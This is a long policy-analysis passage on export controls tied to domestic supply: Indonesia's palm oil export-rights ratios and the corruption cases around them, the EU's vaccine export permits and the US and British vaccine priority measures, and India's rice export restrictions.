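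Events in mid-March support the same conclusion. The price ceilings on packaged oil and the domestic sales requirement ended within days of each other. If the requirement had been keeping shops supplied, their shelves should have become emptier. Instead, oil reappeared at once at almost double the old price, so a lot of it must already have been in warehouses.

The duty probably had too little time to have much effect. Under the February regulation, permits that exporters already held stayed valid for 30 days after it took effect, until about 17 March, the day Lutfi announced the repeal. Some exporters may therefore have shipped on older permits for the whole period, though the January rules had already called for domestic sales.

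The combination of an export ratio and a price ceiling also affects sellers differently depending on whether they export. Suppose palm oil fetches 15,000 rupiah a kilogram on the market and the domestic ceiling is 9,300. A company loses 5,700 rupiah on each kilogram it sells at home. At a ratio of 5, it recovers that loss over five exported kilograms, at 1,140 rupiah each, or about 8 percent of the market price. At a ratio of 3.3, the cost is about 1,700 rupiah per exported kilogram. Exporters could bear such costs when prices were at record levels. Distributors and shopkeepers, however, earned no export rights to offset the temptation to hold oil back or resell it.

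### The export ban of April and May 2022

The levy and subsidy did not bring unbranded oil down to 14,000 rupiah either. On 22 April President Joko Widodo announced an export ban, which took effect on 28 April. It covered crude palm oil, refined palm oil, olein and used cooking oil, although officials had first suggested that crude palm oil would be exempt.

Indonesia's palm exports were 763,000 tonnes in May 2022, compared with 2.23 million in May 2023, according to the Malaysian Palm Oil Board's *Indonesia's palm exports at 2.23 mln t in May* (2023). The average price of unbranded oil fell from about 19,800 rupiah a litre to between 17,200 and 17,600. The president lifted the ban on 23 May, before the price had reached his target, according to Tridge's *Indonesia Lifts Palm Oil Export Ban, Reinstates Domestic Market Obligation*. By then the country was short of storage space for its oil.

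### Export rights earned at home

The system that followed the ban is a true indexed cap. A company that delivers palm oil at the official price for cheap cooking oil earns transferable rights to export a multiple of that amount. Officials often changed this multiple, the cap ratio.

| From | Rule | Cap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Home sales of 20 percent of exports | 5 |
| 10 March 2022 | Home sales of 30 percent of exports | 3.3 |
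| Late March 2022 | Higher export levy, no ratio | none |
| 28 April 2022 | Export ban | 0 |
| 23 May 2022 | Export rights at 1:3 | 3 |
| July 2022 | 1:7 | 7 |
| August 2022 | 1:9 | 9 |
| 1 November 2022 | 1:8 | 8 |
| 1 January 2023 | 1:6 | 6 |
| May 2023 | 1:4, up to 1:9 for some packaged oil | 4 to 9 |

The 1:3 ratio was transitional, according to Fastmarkets' *Indonesia further outlines DMO policy*. Officials then raised the export multiple to clear stocks that had built up during the export ban. They set it at eight in November 2022, as VOI's *Kemendag* (2022) reported, and cut it to six in January 2023 to secure supplies before Ramadan, according to The Star's *Indonesia to tighten palm oil exports from Jan. 1* (2022).

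The cut did not work quickly, because exporters still held rights they had earned at the higher multiples. In February 2023 the government suspended some of these permits until the end of April (Malaysian Palm Oil Board, 2023). It froze rights to export about 3 million tonnes, more than a month's exports, and later released them over nine months at about 336,000 tonnes a month, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Indonesia to gradually ease palm oil exports over nine months*. A cap takes longer to tighten when companies can save their export rights. Freezing the rights solves that problem once, but companies that have had rights frozen will then accept only smaller losses on domestic sales to earn new ones.

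In May 2023 the ministry cut the basic multiple to four and lowered the monthly target for domestic deliveries from 450,000 to 300,000 tonnes, according to *ID government to increase domestic market obligations again for palm oil producers* (Thomas, 2023). Deliveries of 300,000 tonnes would earn 1.2 million tonnes of export rights, and the frozen rights added about a third of a million. Although newspapers called the change a tightening, Kontan's *Indonesia to Ease Palm Oil Domestic Sales Rules Starting May* reports that producers selling oil in simple packs instead of in bulk could export up to nine times what they delivered, and that a ministry official said the total allowance would grow. Exports that month were well above 1.5 million tonnes, partly because of the bonuses and partly because the rule did not cover every palm product.

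The Ministry of Trade's *Peraturan Menteri Perdagangan Nomor 18 Tahun 2024* (2024), which still shapes the system, has several multipliers for packaging, region, exports in general and sales through state food companies. Officials set each separately. Extra export rights for deliveries to eastern Indonesia, where oil is most expensive, make sense as policy, but no single number now gives the cap ratio.

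### What the multiple applies to

Indonesia's cap ratio of 8 is less generous than it looks beside the American 0.5. The American ratio applies to all domestic sales of a chip, while Indonesia's applies only to deliveries under its cheap cooking oil programme, which left out the palm oil used in biodiesel, soap and branded oil sold at market prices.

Indonesia used 20.97 million tonnes of palm oil at home in 2022 and exported 30.80 million, according to industry figures published by the Malaysian Palm Oil Board (2023). A monthly domestic sales target of 300,000 tonnes comes to 3.6 million a year, about a sixth of home use. An export multiple of eight would allow 28.8 million tonnes of exports, or 1.4 tonnes for every tonne of total home use, compared with the actual figure of about 1.5. A multiple of eight was therefore roughly in line with what companies wanted to export, and a multiple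 of four would have cut exports deeply without the bonuses and exemptions.

### False deliveries and relabelled oil

The early rules made it easy to earn export rights with false domestic deliveries, because a producer could use as proof an invoice issued to a distributor in its own corporate group.

Since August 2024, a delivery has counted only after a state food company, a second-tier distributor or a shop has received it, and every company in the chain must report to an online system. A December 2025 rule sends about 35 percent of the cheap oil through state food companies, according to VOI's *New Permendag Issued* (2025). Companies must sell this oil under MinyaKita, a brand owned by the Ministry of Trade, so that shoppers and inspectors can recognise it.

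These rules have not kept the price down. MinyaKita has sold above its legal ceiling under both the old limit of 14,000 rupiah a litre and the present one of 15,700, according to *Indonesia Palm Oil Industry Outlook Q3 2026* (2026), a report by the Indonesian palm oil research institute IPOSS. The average price was 17,311 rupiah in February 2025. IPOSS blames interrupted supplies and weak supervision of a long distribution chain. Underfilling bottles also gets around the ceiling, and in March 2025 officials found bottles marked as one litre that held 750 to 800 millilitres.

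Exporters also had a reason to ship oil under product names the rule did not cover. Exports of three waste products, oil from mill effluent, high-acid residue and empty fruit bunches, rose from 300,000 to 1.8 million tonnes in two years, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *Regulation Number 26/2024 Expands Minyakita DMO to Include Five Palm Oil Products* (2024). Mills were not producing six times as much waste. European demand for waste-based biodiesel explains some of the rise, but exporters could also declare ordinary palm oil as waste to avoid both the domestic market obligation and most of the export tax. The ministry brought the three products under the obligation in October 2024 and restricted exports of two of them in January 2025. In November 2025, customs officers and police seized 87 containers that an exporter had declared as "fatty matter", another exempt product, and said that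 tests had found taxable palm derivatives inside.

### The criminal cases

In April 2022, three days before the president announced the export ban, prosecutors arrested the ministry's director general of foreign trade, Indrasari Wisnu Wardhana, and executives from three palm oil groups, Wilmar, Musim Mas and Permata Hijau. They accused the director general of granting export permits to companies that had not supplied the home market as the rules required. They later added to the case Lin Che Wei, a private economist who had advised the ministry without holding a post there.

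In January 2023 a Jakarta court convicted all five and gave them one to three years in prison. The Supreme Court raised the sentences to between five and eight years. Prosecutors then charged companies in the three groups. In March 2025 a panel of judges found that the companies had done what prosecutors described but that it was not a crime. Within a month prosecutors had arrested the judges for taking bribes to reach that verdict. In September the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and ordered the companies to pay 17.7 trillion rupiah, about $1.1 billion, most of it from Wilmar. Prosecutors handed 13.3 trillion of this to the finance ministry in October. In December a court jailed the judges for 11 years or more.

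In February 2026, prosecutors named customs and industry ministry officials among the suspects in another case. Exporters had allegedly declared crude palm oil as palm mill effluent, a waste product, between 2022 and 2024.

The permit cases concern the first two months of the duty, when an official decided whether a company had supplied enough to the domestic market, and the permit was worth far more than the official's salary. The later system left officials less discretion because the same multiple applies to every company and a computer counts the deliveries, but someone still has to confirm that the deliveries were real.

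### Customers abroad

India buys more palm oil than any other country, and its refiners switch easily between suppliers. They turned to Malaysia when Indonesia introduced its permits in January 2022, and Malaysia overtook Indonesia as India's main source over the following months. India's palm oil imports fell by 10 percent between April and May, according to The Conversation (2022), as buyers also took more soybean and sunflower oil. In May the Indian government dropped import duties on 2 million tonnes a year of each. The measure protected Indian consumers and was not a reprisal, but it also made Indonesian palm oil easier to replace. India had already begun a programme to plant its own oil palms in August 2021.

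China also bought less palm oil, importing about two thirds less in the first quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, but lockdowns and high prices explain much of the drop.

Indonesia won most of the trade back within months by selling cheaply. Its palm oil exports still fell 8.5 percent in 2022, from 33.67 to 30.80 million tonnes. The three-week ban accounts for perhaps half of the drop, if exports that May would otherwise have matched those of May 2023. Indonesia's own biodiesel programme, which used 1.5 million tonnes more than in 2021, accounts for another part. The ratio itself probably drove away few customers. Importers objected most to the sudden stop, as Japan had over soybeans in 1973.

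### Farmers, full tanks and the levy

Palm fruit spoils within a day or two of harvest, so a farmer has to sell it at whatever price the mill offers. Small farmers work about 42 percent of Indonesia's oil palm land. During the ban, mills whose tanks were filling up cut their prices or stopped buying, and farmers protested in Jakarta in May. Palm oil stocks exceeded 7 million tonnes at the end of that month, up from 4.1 million at the end of 2021. Fruit sold for more than 3,000 rupiah a kilogram before the ban, but by early July many farmers were getting less than half that.

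The price of palm fruit kept falling after exports resumed, partly because officials issued new permits slowly. By mid-June they had approved 302,000 tonnes of exports, compared with more than 2 million tonnes shipped in a normal month. The government therefore started a "flush out" programme, which let companies outside the cooking oil scheme export if they paid an extra $200 a tonne.

That fee set a price for the right to export. Crude palm oil cost about $1,130 a tonne in May, and the domestic price ceiling set in January was worth about $640, so a company lost about $490 on each tonne it sold at home at that ceiling. With three tonnes of exports allowed for each tonne sold at home, the loss came to $163 per tonne exported, slightly less than the fee. Companies that could sell at home therefore had reason to do so, and the others could pay the fee instead. The programme aimed to export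 at least a million tonnes by the end of July.

World palm oil prices fell by 11 percent in the month to mid-June as Indonesian oil came back on the market. In July the government suspended the export levy to help empty storage tanks. The levy fund, which pays for biodiesel subsidies and replanting, took in about 35 trillion rupiah in 2022, half the 2021 total. By April 2023 palm fruit was selling for about 2,000 rupiah a kilogram, a price the ministry described as stable, according to VOI's *The Ministry Of Trade Will Lower The DMO Target For Cooking Oil* (2023).

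An effect on output is much harder to find. Production of palm and palm kernel oil was 51.30 million tonnes in 2021 and 51.29 million in 2022, the fourth flat year in a row. An oil palm bears fruit from about its third year and stays in the ground for about 25 years, so any damage to planting would take years to show up in output. By then, ageing trees, expensive fertiliser and a halt to new plantations would also have affected production.

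### When exporters stop wanting permits

The cheap oil programme depends on companies wanting to export. In April 2026 olein for cooking oil cost 17,642 rupiah a litre in Indonesia, but producers had to sell MinyaKita to distributors for 13,500, losing at least 4,100 rupiah on each litre. If each litre sold this way earns the right to export four, producers recover the loss when an export right is worth more than about 1,000 rupiah a litre, or 6 percent of the olein price. IPOSS confirms that its figures for producers' losses leave out what they gain from export rights. When exports are unattractive, the rights are worth less and producers have no reason to accept the loss.

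In 2024 the trade ministry raised the price ceilings to increase domestic supply, explaining that exports had weakened while palm oil had become more expensive, according to VOI (2024). Domestic supply fell more sharply in 2026. Producers delivered 215,359 tonnes under the programme in July 2025, 102,625 in June 2026 and 53,059 in the first 17 days of July 2026, according to Southeast Asia Connect's *Indonesia Trade Ministry says cooking oil supply remains secure* (2026). The ministry said that companies were choosing to export less and that the country was not short of oil. From 1 July 2026 Indonesia also required diesel to contain 50 percent palm-based fuel, up from 40 percent, which left less palm oil to export.

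An indexed cap limits exports when foreign buyers pay well. Indonesia's cap was also meant to supply poor households, but it does this worst when export sales are weak, even if domestic prices are high. In July the ministry ordered producers to supply packaged oil to the home market regardless of how much they exported, as InfoSAWIT's *Indonesia Tightens Palm Cooking Oil Supply Rules* (2026) reported. This restored a plain duty to sell that oil at home.

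Companies still earn export rights by supplying the domestic market, but under a June 2026 regulation only state-owned exporters may ship palm oil from January 2027, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *Indonesia's Ministry of Trade Socializes New Palm Oil Export Framework* (2026). Private companies would transfer their rights to a state exporter. The subsidy for cheap cooking oil would then depend on how much a state exporter will pay for those rights.

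## Vaccine export controls, 2020 and 2021

From 30 January 2021, companies needed a permit to export Covid-19 vaccines from the European Union. Unlike Indonesia's palm oil rules, the permit system set no fixed ratio between domestic supply and exports, so a vaccine maker that supplied Europeans with more doses than it had promised did not earn the right to export more. In the same months the United States, Britain and India kept vaccines at home without announcing any export limit.

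### Masks and medical goods in 2020

Governments had restricted exports of masks, gloves and ventilators a year earlier, mostly through bans and permits. By late April 2020 the WTO had counted 80 countries and customs territories with such measures. Germany banned exports of protective equipment on 4 March, and France requisitioned masks. Both restrictions applied even to other EU members. German customs held up a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland.

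The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded in mid-March by requiring permits for exports of protective equipment from the EU and pressing member states to lift their limits on sales to each other. Mariani notes in *The EU Vaccine Export Regulation and Its Effects on a Globalized World* that the 2021 vaccine rules used the same legal tool. Officials approved about 95 percent of applications in the last month of the equipment scheme, which ended in May 2020. The United States went further in April, when it compelled the American company 3M to ship home 167 million respirators from its factories in China.

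China, which made about half the world's masks, did not formally ban exports. Its government bought up domestic output, and importers brought in about 2 billion masks in five weeks. Chinese factories raised production from about 20 million masks a day to more than 100 million by the end of February. China exported 224 billion masks between March and December, and this new supply did far more to end the shortage than any export limit.

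The effect of export limits on prices is hard to isolate. The World Health Organization said on 3 March 2020 that surgical masks cost six times as much as before the outbreak and N95 respirators three times as much. Most governments imposed their limits after that date, so demand must have caused much of the rise. World Bank economists used a model, before trade data were available, to project that limits by the leading exporters could add about 23 percent to the price of medical supplies.

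Grassia, Mangioni and colleagues simulated the bans in a 2022 article, using a model of how shocks spread through trade networks. In the model, a country gained if it was the only one to restrict exports, but most countries were worse off once many did so, and prices rose even in many of the countries with restrictions. Food exporters had set off a similar chain reaction in 2008. Hayakawa and Imai studied monthly trade in medical goods during 2020 and found that countries with worse outbreaks exported less, but cut their exports less to countries they had close ties with. They estimated the overall effect of the outbreaks, so their results don't show how much trade the export limits stopped.

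### How the EU vaccine permits worked

The EU turned to permits again because AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company, had fallen far behind on its deliveries. Its contract provided for 120 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, but the company delivered 30 million, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Special report* (2022). The contract set out no remedy for the shortfall. AstraZeneca's chief executive said the company had promised only to try its best. The Medicine Maker reported that Britain had signed its contract three months before the EU.

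*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* required a company to apply for permission to export from the member state where it made the vaccine. The company had to report its exports over the previous three months and the doses it had distributed in each EU country since 1 December 2020. The member state normally had two working days to draft a decision, and if the Commission disagreed, the member state had to follow the Commission's opinion.

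Officials could grant an export permit only if the volume did not threaten deliveries under the EU's advance purchase agreements, the contracts by which it had ordered vaccines before regulators approved them. This worked much like a domestic market obligation (DMO) whose size was set by contract. A company could export as much as it liked while its EU deliveries were on schedule, but its exports could be blocked if it fell behind. The regulation also covered active ingredients and cell banks, to stop companies from avoiding it by exporting unfinished vaccine.

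Companies needed no permit to export to most of the EU's neighbours or to 92 poorer countries. Donations, humanitarian aid and deliveries through COVAX, the international programme that pooled vaccine purchases and supplied poorer countries, were also exempt. Britain was not exempt, but the Brexit agreement allowed goods to cross from Ireland into Northern Ireland without export formalities. To close that route, the Commission at first invoked Article 16 of the Northern Ireland protocol, an emergency clause.

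The British and Irish governments objected to the clause at once, because an open border was central to the peace settlement in Northern Ireland. The Commission dropped it within hours, and Ireland agreed to monitor shipments instead, according to Research Professional News' *Manufacturers warn of delays and 'retaliatory measures'*. The final regulation only required companies to report how many doses they had distributed in Northern Ireland.

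### The shipment to Australia

In early March 2021 Italy refused to let AstraZeneca export 250,700 doses to Australia, and the European Commission approved the refusal, as Pharmaceutical Technology reported. Italy argued that Australia was not a vulnerable country and that AstraZeneca was late with its deliveries to the EU. Australia had very few cases, and a factory in Melbourne was about to start making the same vaccine. The blocked doses came to about 0.3 percent of AstraZeneca's shortfall for the quarter, or one dose for every 1,800 people in the EU.

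Australian officials said in April that 3.1 million of the 3.8 million doses their country had ordered from Europe had not arrived. The Commission replied that it had backed only one refusal. Both statements could be true, because a company that expects a refusal may not apply. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how many exports a permit system prevents.

### Reciprocity and proportionality

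On 24 March 2021, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/521* (2021) added two tests for vaccine exports. Officials now had to consider reciprocity, or whether the destination restricted its own exports of vaccines or raw materials to the EU, including through contracts with manufacturers. They also had to consider proportionality, or how the destination's infections, vaccination rate and vaccine supplies compared with the EU's. A company that had met its commitments to the EU could now be refused an export because of the destination government's actions.

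The regulation also ended the exemption for 17 countries, among them Switzerland, Norway and Israel. Citing customs data, the Commission said exporters might be sending vaccines through exempt countries. It published no figures, so the extent of any rerouting is unknown.

Drugmakers had exported 77 million doses from the EU since 1 December, while EU countries had given only 62 million to their own people, Fortune (2021) reported that week. Britain had received 21 million of the exports. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "open roads should run in both directions", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission tightens export authorisation criteria for Covid-19 vaccines*.

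Exports nevertheless continued. The table gives running totals from the start of the scheme, based on two 2021 notices from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *Commission strengthens transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* and *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world*, and on The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals*.

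| Up to | Requests approved | Requests refused | Doses authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2021 | 380 | 1 | 43 million |
| 7 April 2021 | 531 | 1 | 80.1 million |
| 12 October 2021 | More than 2,700 | 1 | 832 million |

The authorised total nearly doubled in the two weeks after the Commission tightened the rules. Britain was the largest destination up to March, with 10.9 million doses, and Japan was the largest by October, with 267.6 million.

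The Commission extended the scheme three times before letting it lapse on 31 December 2021. By late November the EU had exported more than 1.3 billion doses, over half of its production, according to EEAS's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021). From January 2022, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2071* (2021) required companies only to declare their exports to customs, with the number of doses and a manufacturer code.

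### What a fixed ratio would have done

The EU counted 139 million doses exported or given at home up to late March. As a rough comparison, if it had applied the American chip ratio of 0.5, allowing one dose to be exported for every two given at home, companies could have exported only about 46 million of them. Europeans would have had about 31 million more doses when vaccines were scarcest, and Britain would probably have lost more than any other country.

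By October, the same ratio of 0.5 would have done harm without helping Europeans. Companies had delivered 817 million doses within the EU and exported more than a billion, but the cap would have allowed only about 409 million exports. To export a billion, they would have had to sell 2 billion doses in the EU, where three quarters of adults were already fully vaccinated. Officials would have had to keep raising the ratio as home demand fell.

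### American priority orders

The United States used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its own orders first. A company with a "priority-rated" contract must pass the rating on to its suppliers, which must fill rated orders before others. The law protects suppliers from lawsuits if filling rated orders makes them break other contracts. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) describes how the contractor Catalent had to drop an order for an eye disease drug to bottle vaccines.

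None of this banned exports, but it gave foreign customers lower priority for American ingredients and equipment. Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020 and later ran short of supplies, perhaps because its rivals had priority. It received a rating that December, an option that European and Indian vaccine makers did not have.

The government's contracts also reserved the finished doses. A December 2020 executive order gave Americans priority, and American plants had supplied more than 250 million doses to the domestic market by the end of April 2021. In its main early export, the United States sent Canada and Mexico about 4 million AstraZeneca doses, which American regulators had not approved. Most of the roughly one billion doses that the United States made in 2021 eventually went abroad, after domestic demand had weakened.

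Foreign governments and companies described the system as an export ban. Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, complained of an "embargo" in April 2021, and President Macron of France made a similar accusation. Bown calls the claim incorrect, since American suppliers kept exporting ingredients, but adds that the ratings gave foreign plants a convenient excuse for missing their targets. The United States sent materials to the Serum Institute and the German company CureVac that spring. In June it removed the ratings from three vaccine makers whose products American regulators had not authorised.

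The priority system may have worsened the shortage, because suppliers could not charge more for rated orders. If they expected that to last, they had less reason to build new production lines. Bown raises this possibility but does not measure the effect. Demand for some items had also risen beyond anything suppliers had planned for. In May 2021, a maker of the plastic bags used to grow cells for vaccines said it needed 16 to 18 weeks to fill an order, while customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months from other suppliers.

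### British contracts

Britain relied on its purchase contracts. The Court of Auditors found that four of the five contracts Britain had signed by November 2020 included priority delivery. One gave Britain first claim on doses made there. None of the EU's first eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave it priority over other customers.

British ministers said that AstraZeneca's contract required it to supply its British-made doses to Britain first. In March 2021 the president of the European Council accused Britain of imposing an "outright ban" on exports, which the British government denied. The government did not need a ban, because the contract had the same effect until Britain's order was filled.

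In June 2021 a Brussels court ruled that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached its EU contract by reserving plants in Oxford and the Netherlands for British orders. It ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for much more, but the ruling set an enforceable schedule, which the original contract lacked. The two sides settled in September with a new timetable.

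### India's halt and COVAX

India's export halt did the most damage to poorer countries. The Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, was COVAX's main early supplier. India had sent about 66 million doses abroad by April 2021, as gifts, commercial sales and COVAX deliveries. In late March, as infections rose, the government stopped almost all further exports. It did this by instructing manufacturers, without publishing a limit, and officials denied imposing a ban.

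By then the Serum Institute had supplied COVAX with about 28 million doses, and COVAX had expected up to 90 million more in March and April. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which shipped the vaccines, said in mid-May that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose when it should have reached 170 million. India was only partly responsible for the gap, because other manufacturers were also late and rich countries had bought most of the early output, but COVAX had no replacement on a similar scale for the Serum Institute's doses.

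India was recording more than 400,000 new infections a day in early May, so its government had a far stronger case for keeping vaccines than Australia's or Britain's suppliers did. It let exports resume in October, and deliveries to COVAX restarted in late November. COVAX supplied fewer than a billion doses in 2021, about half its original target. India's halt lasted roughly eight months for COVAX, compared with three weeks for Indonesia's palm oil ban. It affected countries that could neither make vaccines nor outbid others for them.

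### Dependence on foreign ingredients

A government that stops vaccine exports risks losing the ingredients it needs to make more. In a 2021 paper for the World Bank, *The Covid-19 Vaccine Production Club*, Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues asked whether this risk was large enough to restrain governments. They used regulatory filings to identify 20 products needed to make or distribute the vaccines, and traced trade in them from 2017 to 2019 among 13 vaccine producers, counting the EU as one.

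The vaccine-producing countries bought 88 percent of their imported key ingredients from one another, compared with 68 percent of their imports of all goods. The share ranged from 76 percent for India to almost 99 percent for Britain. Each producer could therefore hurt the others by withholding ingredients, while most other countries had nothing comparable to withhold. Evenett and colleagues concluded that fear of retaliation might keep vaccines moving among producers but leave other countries exposed to export curbs.

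The EU's trade fits this pattern less well. In 2019 it bought 70 percent of its imports of the 20 products from vaccine producers, only slightly more than the 65 percent for all its imports. The customs categories are also broad, and the figures predate the new vaccines, some of whose ingredients nobody had made at large scale. The data show that producers could have retaliated against each other, but not whether officials considered this.

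Governments' actions in 2021 give some support to the theory. The EU formally refused vaccine to only one country, Australia, which was also one of only three producers that had not been major suppliers of these products to the EU. Britain, the target of much of the EU's anger, supplied Pfizer's Belgian factory with lipids, the fatty molecules that enclose the vaccine's genetic material. According to British press reports, Pfizer warned the Commission that its production would stop if Britain withheld them. The EU and Britain announced talks on the day the Commission adopted its reciprocity test, and no refusal followed.

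The lack of refusals has a simpler explanation, however. Most doses that left the EU were Pfizer's, and Pfizer had largely caught up on its EU deliveries after a short delay, so the original test gave officials little reason to stop them. India's behaviour also fits the theory poorly. India withheld vaccines from other countries while it depended on American equipment and materials and was asking for more of them, yet the United States sent help and did not punish it.

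Mutual dependence is also an unstable restraint when governments cannot see what others are doing. Evenett and colleagues borrow an argument from Green and Porter's 1984 work on cartels, whose members see falling prices but not their rivals' secret sales. A government that receives fewer doses than it expected cannot tell a factory fault from a hidden export limit. If the shortfall is large enough, it may retaliate against a partner that has done nothing wrong. AstraZeneca's low yields in Belgium led to the EU's permit scheme in a similar way, though the EU also suspected that the company was favouring Britain, and the court later found that it was.

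### Contracts, capacity and output

Advance purchases kept more vaccine from poorer countries than formal export limits did, at least at first. By the end of February 2021, seven rich buyers, including the United States, the EU, Britain and Canada, had ordered about 4.3 billion doses, more than three per resident. Buying several kinds of vaccine was sensible because some might have failed, and the orders helped pay for factories. But each order also took a place in the queue for doses, and COVAX had ordered only 1.1 billion.

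Fear of export limits affected where companies made vaccines. Evenett and colleagues report that manufacturers concluded in 2020 that doses made in the United States were unlikely to be exported. Pfizer planned to supply all its customers outside the United States from Belgium. Britain's health secretary reportedly blocked a partnership between Oxford University and the American company Merck over the same fear, and Oxford chose AstraZeneca instead.

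The United States led in output early on, but European plants, including one in Switzerland, overtook it in cumulative production in May 2021, and India did so in June. By Bown's figures, which exclude Chinese vaccines, Europe made more than 2.5 billion doses that year, India 1.6 billion and the United States about 1 billion. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech made nearly three times as many doses in Europe as in the United States.

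Export policy was only one cause. A contractor's plant in Baltimore stopped production for four months after contamination, and about 300 million contaminated or expired doses made there were later destroyed. Companies also had little reason to build enough capacity for the whole world if the new lines would sit idle after the pandemic. Bown argues that American officials could have offered new contracts in early 2021 that paid for extra capacity to serve other countries. Their July order of 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX apparently did not require the company to expand capacity.

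The United States committed about $18 billion to six vaccine candidates in 2020, a small sum compared with the cost of the pandemic. Ahuja and colleagues, cited by Bown, calculated that the country should have spent more than three times as much and backed 27 candidates.

The European Court of Auditors attributed much of the increase in Europe's capacity to manufacturers' own decisions in response to orders from the EU and other customers. Output grew quickly while the permit scheme was in force, so the scheme did not visibly deter investment. That is weak evidence about how stricter limits would affect investment, because the EU allowed almost all exports and companies had planned many of the plants before the scheme existed.

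### Was the EU scheme worth it?

Supporters saw the scheme as a way to learn where doses were going and to put pressure on companies and governments that withheld supplies. The EU had spent €2.7 billion on developing and producing vaccines, and its contracts gave it few ways to enforce delivery. Fortune (2021) quoted one defender of the March changes as saying they gave the EU "a certain leverage" with other producers. The EU was also exporting more than either the United States or Britain at the time.

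The transparency argument is easier to test. The permit system did produce useful data, but the EU could have collected export data without requiring permits from the start, as it did in 2022. Evidence for the pressure argument is thin. By the end of June, five months after the scheme began, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of its contracted volume, and the EU made up the gap mainly with extra doses from Pfizer. The threat may have had a larger effect than the permit figures show, because they would not include any private concessions it secured.

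Critics thought that the EU had done itself serious political harm over 250,700 doses. Evenett (2021) asked in the subtitle of *Export Controls on COVID-19 Vaccines*, written two days after the announcement, whether the EU had "opened Pandora's box". *The EU's misguided export regulation on vaccines*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the power to block exports set a damaging precedent even if the EU never used it. Trade lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg's *EU in 'Damage Control' as Bloc Turns to Vaccine Export Curbs* (2021) saw the controls as a political response to a contract dispute that the EU seemed unlikely to win. The court ruling in June showed that the EU's legal case was stronger than they had thought.

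A better defence of the scheme is that it kept EU countries from imposing their own limits. Belgium, where Pfizer made most of its European doses, had already notified the Commission of a draft law allowing it to restrict medicine exports. After the mask bans of March 2020, it was reasonable to fear that a few countries with factories would stop supplying the rest. A common permit system gave them less reason to restrict exports themselves. Nobody can show that they would have acted alone without it, but a round of national bans inside the EU would have done far more harm than one lost shipment to Australia.

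The damage to trust is harder to measure than the doses. Japan went on buying from Europe, and no government is known to have cut off supplies to the EU in retaliation. But Australia, Britain and Canada later agreed with the American company Moderna to produce vaccines on their own territory. The EU's permits were at most one of their reasons, because they had watched the United States, India and the EU all put their own people first.

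## Rice and fuel export limits, 2022 to 2026

India banned wheat exports in May 2022, little more than a year after it halted vaccine exports, and later limited rice exports. China, Russia and Kyrgyzstan limited fuel exports after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Nearly all these measures were bans, taxes or fixed quotas. A Russian diesel rule from 2023 and a Chinese rule on fuel stocks instead tied exports to domestic supply, but they work in opposite ways.

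### Food after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed the ports through which Ukraine shipped most of its grain, and Chicago wheat futures rose by about half in two weeks. Governments restricted food exports, much as they had in 2008. At their peak that spring, the limits covered about 17 percent of the calories in world trade, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute.

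India offered to make up for the missing Ukrainian wheat, but a heatwave then cut its harvest. On 13 May 2022 the government banned wheat exports, except under existing letters of credit or at the request of another government. Chicago wheat futures rose about 6 percent on the next trading day, although India had supplied only 3 or 4 percent of the world's wheat exports. By August, with the ban still in force, futures were back near their level before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

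### India's rice measures

India matters far more in rice, with about 40 percent of world exports. The invasion of Ukraine raised the price of all kinds of grain, though it did not cause a rice shortage, because Ukraine and Russia export little rice. India then restricted one grade of rice after another.

| From | Measure |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Ban on broken rice, 20 percent duty on white and brown rice |
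| 20 July 2023 | Ban on white rice other than basmati |
| 25 August 2023 | 20 percent duty on parboiled rice |
| 27 August 2023 | Minimum export price of $1,200 a tonne for basmati, cut to $950 in October |
| 28 September 2024 | White rice allowed again at $490 a tonne or more, duty on parboiled rice halved |
| October 2024 | End of the $490 minimum and the remaining duty |
| March 2025 | End of the ban on broken rice |

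Broken rice is grains that crack in milling. Poor households in West Africa eat it, and Chinese farmers feed it to animals. Mills steam parboiled rice in the husk before polishing it. Basmati is a fragrant long-grained rice that sells for two or three times as much. The July 2023 ban covered the largest grade, about 10 million of the 22 million tonnes India exported in 2022. Officials could still allow sales to governments that asked for rice, and they granted set tonnages to Singapore, Bhutan, the Philippines and several African countries.

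None of these measures depended on how much an exporter sold at home, but together they had roughly the same effect as a cap on the ratio of exports to domestic use. India exported about 0.19 tonnes of rice for each tonne it used at home in 2022, and about 0.15 in 2023, when exports fell to just under 18 million tonnes. An indexed cap of 0.15 on all rice would have kept about as much grain in the country and let exporters choose which grades to ship.

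### White rice sold as parboiled

Export limits gave Indian rice traders, like Indonesian palm oil exporters, a reason to relabel what they shipped. In August 2023 the Indian government said it had credible reports that traders were shipping white rice under the customs codes for parboiled and basmati rice. One basmati contract that month was priced at $359 a tonne, when the average was $1,214. Parboiled exports were 21 percent higher than a year earlier, though some of the increase was real parboiled rice, bought by foreign buyers who could not get white rice.

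The duty on parboiled rice and the minimum price for basmati were meant to close these routes. The minimum price also blocked sales of genuine basmati that cost less, and exporters complained until the government lowered it.

### Prices in India and abroad

The price of Thai rice, the usual benchmark, rose from about $550 a tonne in July 2023 to about $635 in August and $660 in January 2024. The Indian ban was one cause. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, had also begun, and India had its driest August in more than a century. The United Arab Emirates and Russia briefly stopped rice exports too. Thailand and Vietnam kept exporting, and Vietnam exported a record amount in 2023, which is one reason prices did not triple as they had in 2008.

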